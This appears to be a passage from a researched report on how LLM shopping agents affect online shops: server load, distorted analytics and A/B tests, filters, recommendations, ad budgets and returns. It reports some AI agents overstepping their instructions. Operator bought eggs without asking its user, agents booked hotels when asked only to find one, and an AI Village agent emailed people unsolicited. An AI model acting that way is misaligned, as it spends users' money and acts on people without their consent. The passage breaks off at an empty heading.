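An agent that shops for a customer may replace the customer's visit instead of adding to it. Akamai warns that AI agents reduce page views on publishers' sites and forums, which costs the owners advertising revenue but should also reduce the load on their servers. Agents could reduce page views and server load at shops too. On Amazon, people took about 2.6 times as many actions per session as Lu and colleagues' agents.

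If delegated agents also took that few actions per visit, and each action caused as many requests as a person's, a shop's load would fall unless agents made more than 2.6 times as many visits as the customers they replaced. They might well do so, because a person may compare prices at two or three shops, but an agent can check twenty with little extra effort from its user. If the user then buys from one shop, the other nineteen get the traffic without the sale. Simulated shoppers don't replace anyone's visit, so all of their traffic is extra.

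### Which sites and studies are at risk

The formula suggests that agents in a study can use up to roughly one-eleventh of the capacity that people leave free before the average slowdown reaches 10%. For the shop in the example, that means four agents at a time. A large marketplace with thousands of times the capacity could handle thousands of times as many.

Overload is therefore a risk mainly for small independent shops with a fixed number of servers, particularly during sales or if most of their pages have to be generated anew for each request. The riskiest studies run many browsers at once on a single site, set no limit on steps or retries, and repeatedly search or go through checkout. Training is more likely to work this way than a single benchmark run. Separate teams can also overload a shop together, even if each sends only a few agents.

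An outside team usually can't see how much spare capacity a shop has. Slower pages are a warning sign, but by then customers are already waiting longer. The owner is better able to set a safe limit, for instance in a permission file like the one Marro and colleagues propose.

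## Distorted statistics, experiments and recommendation data

Twenty agents spread over a day wouldn't slow a shopping site down, but they could still distort its records. The shop logs their sessions alongside its customers', and staff use those logs to judge designs, forecast demand and train recommendation systems. How much the records are distorted depends on the agents' share of sessions and how differently they behave from people.

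### Averages

Take the conversion rate. If a share *e* of all sessions come from agents, people buy in a share *h* of their sessions and agents buy in a share *a* of theirs, then:

measured conversion rate = (1 − e) × h + e × a

Suppose people buy in 3% of their sessions and agents account for 2% of all sessions. If the agents buy in 82% of their sessions, roughly as Lu and colleagues' simulated shoppers did, the shop's measured conversion rate is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 82% = 4.58%. That is 53% above the true rate, although customers' behavior has not changed. If the researchers block the agents' orders, the agents buy nothing and the measured rate is 2.94%.

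A study can reach a 2% share of sessions without being huge. A thousand agents running one session each would make up that share at a shop that had 49,000 sessions from people over the same period.

The error in the average is e × (a − h), so the average stays correct if agents buy as often as people do. Agents that nearly always buy distort it far more than agents that never buy, because their 82% purchase rate is much further from the human rate of 3% than zero is. In the example, the error is 1.58 percentage points when agents nearly always buy and 0.06 when they never do.

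Blocking the orders doesn't protect every statistic, though. Suppose people start checkout in 2,940 of those 49,000 sessions and buy in 1,470, a completion rate of 50%. If 820 of the thousand agents start checkout and stop before ordering, the rate drops to 39%, and an owner might redesign a checkout page that had nothing wrong with it. Agents are only 2% of all sessions, but they affect the completion rate this much because they are 22% of the sessions that reach checkout.

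Trends can mislead too, because the agents' share changes. Akamai found that agent activity fell in nearly every industry after Cyber Week 2025, the shopping week that includes Black Friday. If the share in the example fell from 2% to 1%, the measured conversion rate would drop from 4.58% to 3.79%, and it would look as if customers had lost interest.

An owner who knew *e* and *a* could calculate the true rate from the measured one, but rough guesses don't help much. If the agents buy 82% of the time and their share is somewhere between 1% and 3%, a measured rate of 4.58% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2.2% to 3.8%.

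### A/B tests

An A/B test compares two measured rates, so the errors may cancel out. Let eC be the agents' share of sessions with the existing version and eT their share with the new one, and let D be the true effect of the new version on people's conversion rate. If agents behave alike in both versions, the shop measures:

existing version: (1 − eC) × h + eC × a

new version: (1 − eT) × (h + D) + eT × a

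The difference between the two is:

measured effect = (1 − eT) × D + (eT − eC) × (a − h)

The term containing D is the true effect, slightly diluted. The rest is an error caused by the unequal shares and unrelated to the design. The table shows the measured effect, in percentage points, when the new version truly raises people's conversion rate from 3% to 3.1%.

| Where the agents are | If they buy 82% of the time | If they never buy |
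|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2% of sessions in both versions | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2% of sessions in the new version only | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| 2% of sessions in the existing version only | −1.48 | 0.16 |

If agents that buy often visit only one version, the test either exaggerates the improvement almost seventeenfold or makes the better design look much worse. Far fewer agents would be enough to hide the true gain of 0.1 percentage points. This would happen if about 127 of the existing version's 100,000 sessions came from agents that buy 82% of the time.

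Equal shares of agents in both versions hardly change the expected result, but they can make it noisier, because a conversion rate of 4.58% varies more from sample to sample than one of 3%. Because of this and the slight dilution, a test with 2% eager buyers in both versions needs about 56% more sessions to detect the same improvement with the same reliability. If the agents never buy, it needs only about 2% more.

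The formula also assumes that agents buy at the same rate in both versions. If the new version raises the agents' purchase rate by A points, the measured effect increases by eT × A. Suppose a shop tests a "best seller" label that raises people's purchase rate by 0.1 points and agents' by 5 points. With agents at 2% of sessions in both versions, the shop measures an effect of 0.198 points, about twice the effect on people. No check on the balance between the groups would reveal this error, because the groups are balanced.

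### How unequal shares arise

Random assignment should send about half of the agents to each version, but several things can make the split uneven. A team may point its agents at one version's address, perhaps to try out that design. Testing software often uses a cookie, a small file in the browser, to remember which version a visitor has seen, so agents started from copies of one browser profile may all get the same version. One version may also be harder for agents to use. For example, if it redirects visitors to another page, some agents may fail to follow the redirect and never be counted.

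Bot filters can create an imbalance of their own. In a test of an image carousel on Microsoft's MSN site, the bot filter flagged very active visitors, who were concentrated in one version. The new version appeared to do worse, but the result turned positive when analysts accounted for this imbalance.

Analysts look for such problems by counting the visitors in each group. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* defines a mismatch as a difference from the planned split that is larger than chance would explain, such as 51.2% and 48.8% in a test planned as 50/50. The results are unreliable until someone finds the cause.

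The usual check is a chi-squared test like the one that applies to the purchase counts in Lu and colleagues' study. Suppose each version gets 100,000 sessions from people, and 2,041 agents, all in the new version, make up 2% of its sessions. The total is 202,041, so an even split would put about 101,020 in each group. Each group is about 1,020 away from that figure, and the test gives:

χ² = 2 × (1,020.5² ÷ 101,020.5) ≈ 20.6

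Chance would produce a gap this large about six times in a million, so the check would detect the problem. In a smaller test, with 10,000 people and 204 agents, the same 2% share gives a chi-squared of 2.06 and a p-value of 0.15, so the check would miss the problem even though the measured effect would be just as wrong. The check would also miss the 127 agents that can cancel a 0.1-point gain, because two randomly assigned groups of about 100,000 commonly differ in size by several hundred.

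Sample ratio mismatches are fairly common even without agents. Microsoft Research's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (2020) reports that about 6% of A/B tests at Microsoft had one. LinkedIn's rate was once about 10% for tests that counted only users who met some condition, such as opening a particular page. Both companies have experienced testing teams, so smaller shops may not do better.

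Optimizely checks the group sizes continuously during a test, so a shop can stop a faulty one early. But an imbalance caused by agents looks the same in the totals as one caused by a programming error in the assignment. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, a web guide for analysts, calls finding the cause "often extremely challenging" and sorts the possible causes by the stage of the experiment at which they appear.

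### What standard filters catch

Filters would solve most of these problems if they could recognize the agents. Google Analytics and Optimizely rely on the International Spiders and Bots List from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB). Google adds findings from its own research, and site owners can't turn its filter off. Optimizely doesn't apply its filter to events it has already recorded. Adobe's *Understand and configure bot rules* recommends the list as a minimum and suggests trying any filter on a small set of data first, because removing bots can shift the figures that managers use as targets.

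The list identifies visitors by their user agent, the short text that contains a browser's or bot's name and version. IAB (2016) describes two files, one of accepted browsers and one of known robots. With some exceptions, a visitor counts as human if its name matches the first file and doesn't match the second. This catches search engine crawlers, other bots that identify themselves and simple scripts with unfamiliar names. An AI agent using ordinary Chrome counts as human because Chrome is in the file of accepted browsers.

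Adding names to the list would help only if agents identified themselves by distinct names. *OpenAI Atlas and Customer Journey Analytics*, a post on Adobe's community site, notes that when a person browses with OpenAI's Atlas, its user agent looks like that of any other browser built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome. The shop's analytics scripts also run normally. Even if a shop could identify Atlas traffic, it would have to keep the data from people who use Atlas as an everyday browser.

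Behavior is a better clue. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site and ran seven agents on it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions, split between shopping, booking a flight and posting in a forum. The researchers also recruited 56 students to do the same tasks on their own computers. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts sessions into categories, on browser details and how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

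Browser details alone were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Behavior distinguished the agents from people and from one another. For example, some pasted text instead of typing it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The classifier detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet security company, detected only one.

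A shop would probably get slightly worse results. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on sessions from the same seven agents, and a new agent might behave differently. Their human sample came from one university. Most shops' analytics also don't record mouse movements, and collecting them would mean tracking customers more closely.

False alarms would also matter, because people greatly outnumber agents. If 200 of 10,000 sessions were run by agents, a filter that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of human sessions would remove 98 human sessions. Losing those 98 would barely affect the overall conversion rate if they came from typical customers, but if they came from unusually active ones, as on MSN, the filter could distort the results it was supposed to correct.

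### How clicks become recommendations

A recommendation system learns from records of who looked at what. One long-established method, item-based collaborative filtering, starts from a table with a row for each visitor and a column for each product. A 1 marks each product page that the visitor opened. Two products count as similar if the same visitors tend to open both:

similarity = visitors who opened both ÷ √(visitors who opened A × visitors who opened B)

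The shop suggests products similar to those a customer has already viewed. Suppose 100 people opened a smart speaker's page, 100 opened a clock radio's page and 10 people opened both. The similarity is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If 50 simulated shoppers with identical instructions then open both pages, the similarity rises to 60 ÷ 150, or 0.4, and customers who look at the speaker are much more likely to see the clock radio as a suggestion.

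Agents distort the data most for products with few visitors. If each product had 10,000 viewers and 1,000 people had opened both, it would take 5,000 agents to produce the same change. Small sellers and new products are therefore likely to gain or lose the most from a study that repeats one task many times.

Other systems also learn a profile of each customer, usually a list of numbers that summarizes the customer's tastes. A simulated shopper with its own cookie gets its own profile, so it affects customers only indirectly, through what the system learns about the products. A delegated agent that uses a customer's account adds its clicks to that customer's history. If it opened the pages of twenty speakers to compare prices, the customer's profile might come to resemble an audio enthusiast's.

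### A social network of agents

These recommendation systems assume that visitors' tastes last from one visit to the next. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, using Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026. Like Reddit, Moltbook has forums on many topics, but only AI agents can post, and people can only read.

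The data covered ten weeks and included about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments by 175,000 agents in 6,200 forums. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 80,000 agents with at least five posts or comments. They trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks and used each to predict which new forums an agent would join in the tenth. The table shows recall, the share of an agent's new forums that appeared among the method's top ten suggestions, averaged over agents.

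| Method | Basis for its suggestions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Forums that share participants with the agent's earlier forums | 2.36% |
| LightGCN | The network of links between agents and forums | 2.36% |
| TopPopular | The most active forums overall | 2.32% |
| SASRec | The order of the agent's earlier activity | 2.32% |
| BPR-MF | A learned profile of each agent | 1.53% |
| UserKNN | What similar agents did | 1.52% |
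| HybridMF | A learned profile plus the content of posts | 1.31% |
| ContentBased | Forums whose content resembles the agent's posts | 0.56% |
| Random | Chance | 0.00% |

The top four methods were statistically indistinguishable, so suggesting the most popular forums to everyone worked about as well as anything else. Four of the methods below the top group tried to model individual agents, and ItemKNN did significantly better than each of them. All the figures are low, partly because most agents had joined very few of the forums.

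Li and colleagues found no sign that more data would make the individual profiles helpful. Even among agents with at least 100 posts or comments in the training period, BPR-MF reached a recall of just 0.24%, compared with 0.84% for ItemKNN. Predictions also got no worse with a gap of up to four weeks between training and testing. With people, older data usually makes predictions worse because their interests drift.

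The agents' descriptions of themselves were nearly useless for making recommendations. About 63% of the active agents had one, such as "An AI lobster exploring the AI world", but recommendations based only on these descriptions had a recall of 0.11%. This may not apply to simulated shoppers, whose profiles are usually much longer than the Moltbook median of 33 characters. Still, it gives a shop some reason to doubt that an agent's clicks will reflect its stated character.

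Li and colleagues hypothesize that on Moltbook, a site's structure, such as the popularity of its forums, matters more than personal taste. Their grouping of the methods is open to question because they describe the top four as working without lasting profiles of individual agents, but LightGCN, one of the four, learns a set of numbers for each agent. The study also had no human users on the same site, so its comparison with people relies on findings from other datasets.

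Li and colleagues infer that if agents mix with human users on a site, its recommendation system may learn weaker or distorted profiles and rely too heavily on popularity. They also expect unidentified agents to lower the scores of personalized methods in tests, which could lead a company to choose the wrong method for its customers. Both effects are plausible, but the study never mixed human and agent data, so it did not measure either one. It also concerned forum posts, whereas a shopper normally arrives with a specific need. A direct test would be to add known agent sessions to a shop's records in increasing amounts, retrain the system each time and measure how well it serves people.

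### What agents would teach a shop

Experiments in imitation shops give a better idea of which products agents would push up the rankings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a sandbox called ACES that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, placing products and labels at random and slightly altering prices, ratings and review counts. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate the effect of each one from the appeal of the product itself.

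In tests, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all selected products in the top row more often. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection about fivefold, from 4.5%.

Labels mattered too. The table shows how the choice of a product with a 10% chance of selection would change.

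| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

If a shop learned from these choices without knowing that agents made them, it would overestimate how much its own endorsements influence people and draw mistaken conclusions about where to place products. It could also create a feedback loop in which agents choose products in the top row, their clicks count as evidence of quality, and the ranking system keeps those products at the top. Similarly, if a shop awarded its "Overall Pick" label based on sales, agents' purchases would help the labelled product keep it.

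Many ranking systems try to prevent such loops by correcting for people's tendency to click on whatever they see first, so a click far down the page counts for more than one at the top. But a correction based on people's habits wouldn't account for Gemini's preference for the right-hand columns, so the system would overestimate the appeal of products there.

Agents also concentrated their purchases on certain products, and in some categories they never bought certain brands. Claude chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of fitness watch trials, while the other two AI models each chose it in about 25%. A study that used only Claude would therefore raise that watch's popularity ranking more than a study that used several models.

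Sellers might be able to influence agents fairly easily. When Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to an agent, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but about a quarter produced large gains. If agents' choices feed into recommendations, sellers who write for agents could get their products ranked higher in the suggestions people see.

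ACES had no human participants, so it can't show how far agents differ from customers. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people in a simpler experiment. In more than 80,000 trials, agents running on 17 language models chose between two products in a practice shop. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same pairs. Persuasive messages such as "This product is a best seller!" shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the order of viewing by 4. The agents' choices often shifted three to ten times as much, and in some cases by more than 90 points.

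Shops often run A/B tests on these same things. If a few agents react strongly to a new label during a test, as in the 5-point example above, the shop could attribute that reaction to customers.

The details will have changed since these experiments, which used models from 2025 or earlier. In ACES, an update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a shop can't measure agents' biases once and keep using that measurement to correct its data. Instructions didn't remove the biases. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to it and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but they still favored certain positions. An agent simulating a thrifty shopper might react in much the same way.

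### The same problem in online surveys

Researchers who study human behavior online already face a similar problem. Many recruit participants through websites that pay people to fill in surveys, and some participants use a language model to help with the work or do it for them. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of "LLM pollution". In partial mediation, a person uses a model for part of the task, such as wording an answer. In full delegation, an agent completes the whole study. Spillover occurs when people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, even if it isn't.

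All three have counterparts in shopping records. One customer might ask a chatbot which speaker to buy and then go straight to that speaker's page. Another might have an agent make the purchase. A third might stop trusting "best seller" labels after reading that bots inflate sales. An economist using the shop's logs to study how people search would misread all three sessions, though only the second would contain an agent's clicks.

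In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some answers contained phrases that revealed AI use, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Copying and pasting doesn't prove AI use, however. Simple precautions seemed to help. An earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), reports that only 4.7% tried to copy or paste in the main study, which blocked both and checked for bots. But a few participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

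Participants' use of language models appears to be common in online research. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, puts reported use at nearly a third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of text. The dispute is mainly about full delegation, where an AI agent does the whole task. It began in earnest with a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed that an AI agent could complete surveys undetected and called this a potential existential threat to online survey research.

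Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found little sign that AI agents were answering online surveys. They surveyed 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their test flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1% from any other platform. The flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms were several times as important as automated responses.

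Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Across seven platforms, the share of participants who failed their tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41%. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed. If genuine participants failed at the same rate online and the tests caught every agent, agents made up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst.

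The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the gap. A person who relies heavily on a chatbot might fail a test for AI without being an agent. Gordon and colleagues also recruited people with high approval ratings from earlier studies, which could have contributed to the difference.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, paid for Gordon and colleagues' study and developed the detection tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. The trial also covered only five AI systems, and fraudsters may use others.

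In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) in turn make a similar complaint about Westwood, who has withheld his agent's code. They argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that watches for suspicious patterns over time. They also accuse Westwood of treating people who get help from a chatbot as part of the same threat as autonomous agents. Gordon, a co-author of the reply, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company.

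Autonomous agents seem to have been rare on the better survey platforms, though the evidence comes largely from people with ties to one of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes other researchers who consider careless human participants the bigger problem. But agents may become more common. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that freely available agents could complete a survey for little more than the cost of electricity, which weakens the argument that agents are too expensive to be worth using.

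People have less reason to secretly send agents to a shop than to a survey, because nobody gets paid for browsing. But a survey can include trick questions and ask for written answers, which Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues found the most reliable way to tell agents from people. A shop can't question customers before they buy, so it has to rely mostly on their clicks.

### Evidence from real shops and the case for keeping agents' records

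None of these studies measured how much agents had distorted a real shop's statistics, A/B tests or recommendations. The nearest evidence is the security companies' traffic counts, but averages over many sites are a poor guide to a small shop, where a single study could make up 2% of a month's sessions.

A shop that knew which sessions came from agents could measure the distortion. It could calculate its conversion rate with and without those sessions, and repeat its A/B analyses and retrain its recommendation system on data from human shoppers alone. Platforms that run their own simulations, such as Shopify, are best placed to do this.

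A shop that can identify agents' sessions shouldn't necessarily delete them. Snowplow, which sells software for tracking agents, argues that agents' data is valuable but currently mixed up with people's. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. An owner could learn from records of delegated agents, for example, that the agents keep failing at the delivery form and that the shop is losing real orders as a result.

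In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) proposes also using the records for recommendations. The system would learn from the customer's and the agent's histories together, while keeping track of which of the two is making a request. An agent may state exactly what its user wants, such as a laptop under $1,000 with a long battery life, whereas a shop usually has to guess this from a person's clicks.

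Sun's proposal covers only agents that act for real customers. A simulated shopper's history doesn't reflect any customer's wishes, and Sun warns that algorithms built around simulated users often fail with real ones, who change their minds and abandon tasks halfway. Simulated shoppers' records could still help an owner find broken pages or compare designs, as long as they stay out of the data the shop uses to learn about people. Both uses depend on a reliable label, which agents could supply by identifying themselves with a digital signature.

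## Costs to sellers, advertisers and other shoppers

Simulated shoppers can cost advertisers money even when there are too few of them to slow the site or noticeably change its statistics, because advertisers pay for each click on most sponsored listings. On Amazon, an advertiser sets a daily budget and a maximum price per click, and can start with as little as $10, according to Amazon Ads. It can also cap spending on a group of campaigns. Amazon Ads' *How to plan and set up your advertising budget for Sponsored Products* explains that all campaigns in the group stop once spending reaches the cap.

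### How often agents click on advertisements

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, tested four agents on an imitation hotel-booking site with a banner advertisement and sponsored listings. Each agent did each of ten tasks ten times. Seven tasks were to book a holiday, and three were only to find or look for a hotel.

| Agent | Banner clicks in 100 runs | Clicks on sponsored listings in 100 runs | Reservations in the 30 "find" runs |
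|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 47 | 20 | 30 |

The banner offered a Valentine's deal at a romantic hotel in Paris, which suited most of the tasks. Agents would probably click less on advertisements unrelated to their goal. Small changes to the page also affected what agents clicked. When Stöckl and Nitu replaced the banner's text with an image, GPT-4o's banner clicks fell to 18 and its clicks on sponsored listings rose to 44. On a live site, that shift would have changed which advertiser paid.

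*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that descriptive labels in a page's code can make agents reliably click advertisements they had previously ignored. An advertiser who adds such labels to attract customers' agents would also attract simulated shoppers. Agents in Allouah and colleagues' sandbox were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, but advertisers pay for a click whether or not a purchase follows.

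### Which clicks advertisers should not pay for

The main industry standard is the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). The council accredits companies' methods of counting views and clicks. Under its standard, traffic can be invalid whatever the operator intended, so even a well-meant study can produce invalid traffic. The council says in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that it avoids the word "fraud" because fraud implies intent, which isn't always possible to establish.

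The standard divides invalid traffic into two categories. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, for instance with lists of known bots and data-center addresses. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to detect, and includes automated browsing with testing tools or custom software. Accredited companies must remove known general invalid traffic from the counts they use for billing. The council strongly encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind too, but doesn't require it for basic accreditation.

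Simulated shoppers fall under this standard. Lu and colleagues ran Chrome on Amazon without a visible window, and the standard lists such "headless" browsers as an example of general invalid traffic. An agent in an ordinary browser window would more likely count as sophisticated invalid traffic, so a platform that did only what the standard requires could bill advertisers for the agent's clicks.

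Amazon does more than the minimum to filter invalid clicks. In a letter of 8 July 2026, the chief executive of the Media Rating Council confirmed Amazon's accreditation for counting clicks on Sponsored Products, including the removal of sophisticated invalid traffic (Ivie, 2026). But the letter gives no figures for how many LLM agents Amazon's filters catch, and the accreditation standard predates these agents.

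Agents that shop on a person's behalf are harder to classify, because that person may buy the product after the agent clicks on its advertisement. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" agent activity among its "grey-areas". The council plans to finish its new AI standards in phases by early 2027.

Filters can also miss bots that openly identify themselves. Adalytics, an advertising technology company, found evidence that large advertisers had paid for advertisements shown to such bots, even though some of these advertisers were spending millions of dollars a year on tools to avoid bots. The evidence concerned views, not clicks on a shop's sponsored listings. Publishers can lose money too. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that a few advertisers have cut their spending because they can't tell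 agents' visits from people's.

### A seller's daily budget

Suppose a seller has a daily advertising budget of $20 and pays $1 a click. One in ten people who click buys the product, and each sale brings in $15 of profit before advertising costs. On a normal day, 20 people click, two buy, and the seller makes 2 × $15 − $20 = $10.

Suppose a seller pays $1 per click for a sponsored listing and has a daily budget of $20. One morning, a research team sends 75 simulated shoppers with the same task. If 20% of them click on the listing, which was Operator's click rate for sponsored listings in the hotel test, they use up $15. Only five people can then click before the advertisement disappears for the day.

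| | Clicks by people | Average sales | Advertising cost after any refund | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 20 | 2 | $20 | $10.00 |
| Agents, no refund | 5 | 0.5 | $20 | −$12.50 |
| Agents, refund after that day | 5 | 0.5 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Agents, money restored that morning | 20 | 2 | $20 | $10.00 |

A late refund returns the $15 but leaves the seller $7.50 worse off than on a normal day, because it doesn't bring back the missed customers. The loss would be smaller if some of those customers found the product through its unpaid listing. On a large marketplace, the agents would probably also spread their clicks over more advertisers, unless the team kept repeating one narrow task.

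On Amazon's seller forum, Seller_5xG0GbJvs9AU0 complained that someone kept clicking their ads and using up a $20 budget. An Amazon employee replied that the company usually catches invalid clicks within a few hours and credits sellers who have already paid for them. The post doesn't show whether a bot was responsible.

Google has a similar system for its own advertisements. Google's *About invalid traffic* says that if the company detects an invalid click before the end of the month, it returns the money to the campaign's budget. If it detects the click later, it gives a credit "where appropriate and possible", but doesn't correct the standard campaign report. An advertiser who looks only at that report could see many clicks and few sales, and drop an advertisement that people liked.

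Advertisers can ask Google to investigate suspicious clicks from the last 60 days, but Google won't confirm whether a particular click was invalid. Researchers usually publish long after those 60 days have passed, which is too late to help an affected advertiser make a claim.

Amazon makes a related argument in its lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser. In the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says it must spend engineering resources to filter out agents' ad views before it bills advertisers. This is a real cost, since an agent in Comet looks like a person using Chrome. But Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect, and Perplexity accuses it of putting advertisements ahead of customers' convenience.

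Amazon put its damages at "well in excess of $260,000". It earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, or about $260,000 every two minutes. An appeals court wasn't persuaded by the alleged harms when it lifted a temporary ban on Comet in August 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

### Held stock, bookings and returns

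Where shops reserve items in carts, Little's law also gives the average number of units that agents keep from customers:

units held = units added to carts per hour × length of the hold in hours

If agents add 20 units an hour to their carts and each hold lasts 30 minutes, they tie up ten units at a time. With a 24-hour hold, the number rises to 480. Even ten units might be a small shop's whole supply of a popular shoe in one size, though they would hardly matter for a product with thousands in stock.

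The best-known cases of programs taking scarce goods involve older, scripted bots that buy up concert tickets or limited-edition sneakers, usually for resale. The United States passed a law against ticket bots in 2016. A simulated shopper, by contrast, would hold an item that its operator doesn't want. The studies described earlier, which used LLM agents as simulated shoppers, don't report how much stock the agents held, if any.

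In the hotel test, three of the four LLM agents sometimes made a reservation when asked only to find a hotel. The site was an imitation, so no hotel lost a room. On a live site, such a booking could hold a room that nobody would use, and the hotel might turn away a paying guest unless someone canceled the booking in time.

Returned orders would also cost sellers money. The agents in Lu and colleagues' experiment made 817 "purchases", though they probably stopped before paying. If they had placed real orders and the team had returned everything, sellers would have lost about $9,800, assuming each parcel cost them $6 each way. That is more than three times what the researchers spent on the language model.

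### Messages that people have to answer

A simulated shopper might also ask a seller about sizes or delivery. If 200 agents each sent one question and each reply took five minutes, the seller would spend almost 17 hours answering them.

In 2021, before LLM agents, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities used an automated system to email websites about privacy law, and many of the emails imitated inquiries from real users. One, supposedly from a resident of Nice, cited California's civil code and asked for a reply within 45 days. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* quotes Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, who said the message "terrified" a friend who runs a nonprofit. He expected many businesses to pay lawyers to help them reply, and wanted Princeton to reimburse some of them.

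Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologized and permanently stopped the emails. His team told recipients to disregard the earlier message and deleted all the responses. Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project was not human subjects research because it studied websites' policies and practices, but that decision didn't protect the people who had to read and answer the emails.

LLM agents have also sent people unwanted messages, though not as shoppers. In December 2025, an agent in AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, published logs showing the agent working on the email over more than one session. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, AI Village's operators said the mass emailing had begun only recently and they hadn't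 yet considered what to do about it. They then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

### Purchases the customer didn't want

A mistake by a delegated shopping agent can cost the customer money. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short.

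Shops can make such mistakes more likely through dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* tested six agents on imitation websites. In one scenario, the shop automatically added a warranty to the cart, so an agent that went straight to checkout would buy something its user hadn't asked for. When a site had one dark pattern, agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

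The tests also covered news and streaming sites and patterns such as manipulative cookie pop-ups, so this figure isn't the rate of mistaken purchases. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may behave differently, but the agents that completed the most tasks were also the most vulnerable. Even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick reduced the agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

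Agents make mistakes on honest sites too. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Avenir-Web* that their agent completed 53.7% of 300 tasks on live websites. Most of the failures probably did no harm, and today's best agents are likely to complete more tasks. An agent that fails to find a product wastes some of its user's time, but if it orders the wrong one, the user has to arrange a return and the seller has to take the product back.

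Amazon says in its complaint that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that customers may miss important product information. It also says that Comet doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer is already expecting. These disadvantages are plausible, but PPC Land's account of the complaint gives no figures for how often customers ended up with a worse purchase. Perplexity argues that easier shopping leads to more sales and happier customers.

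### Passwords and payment details

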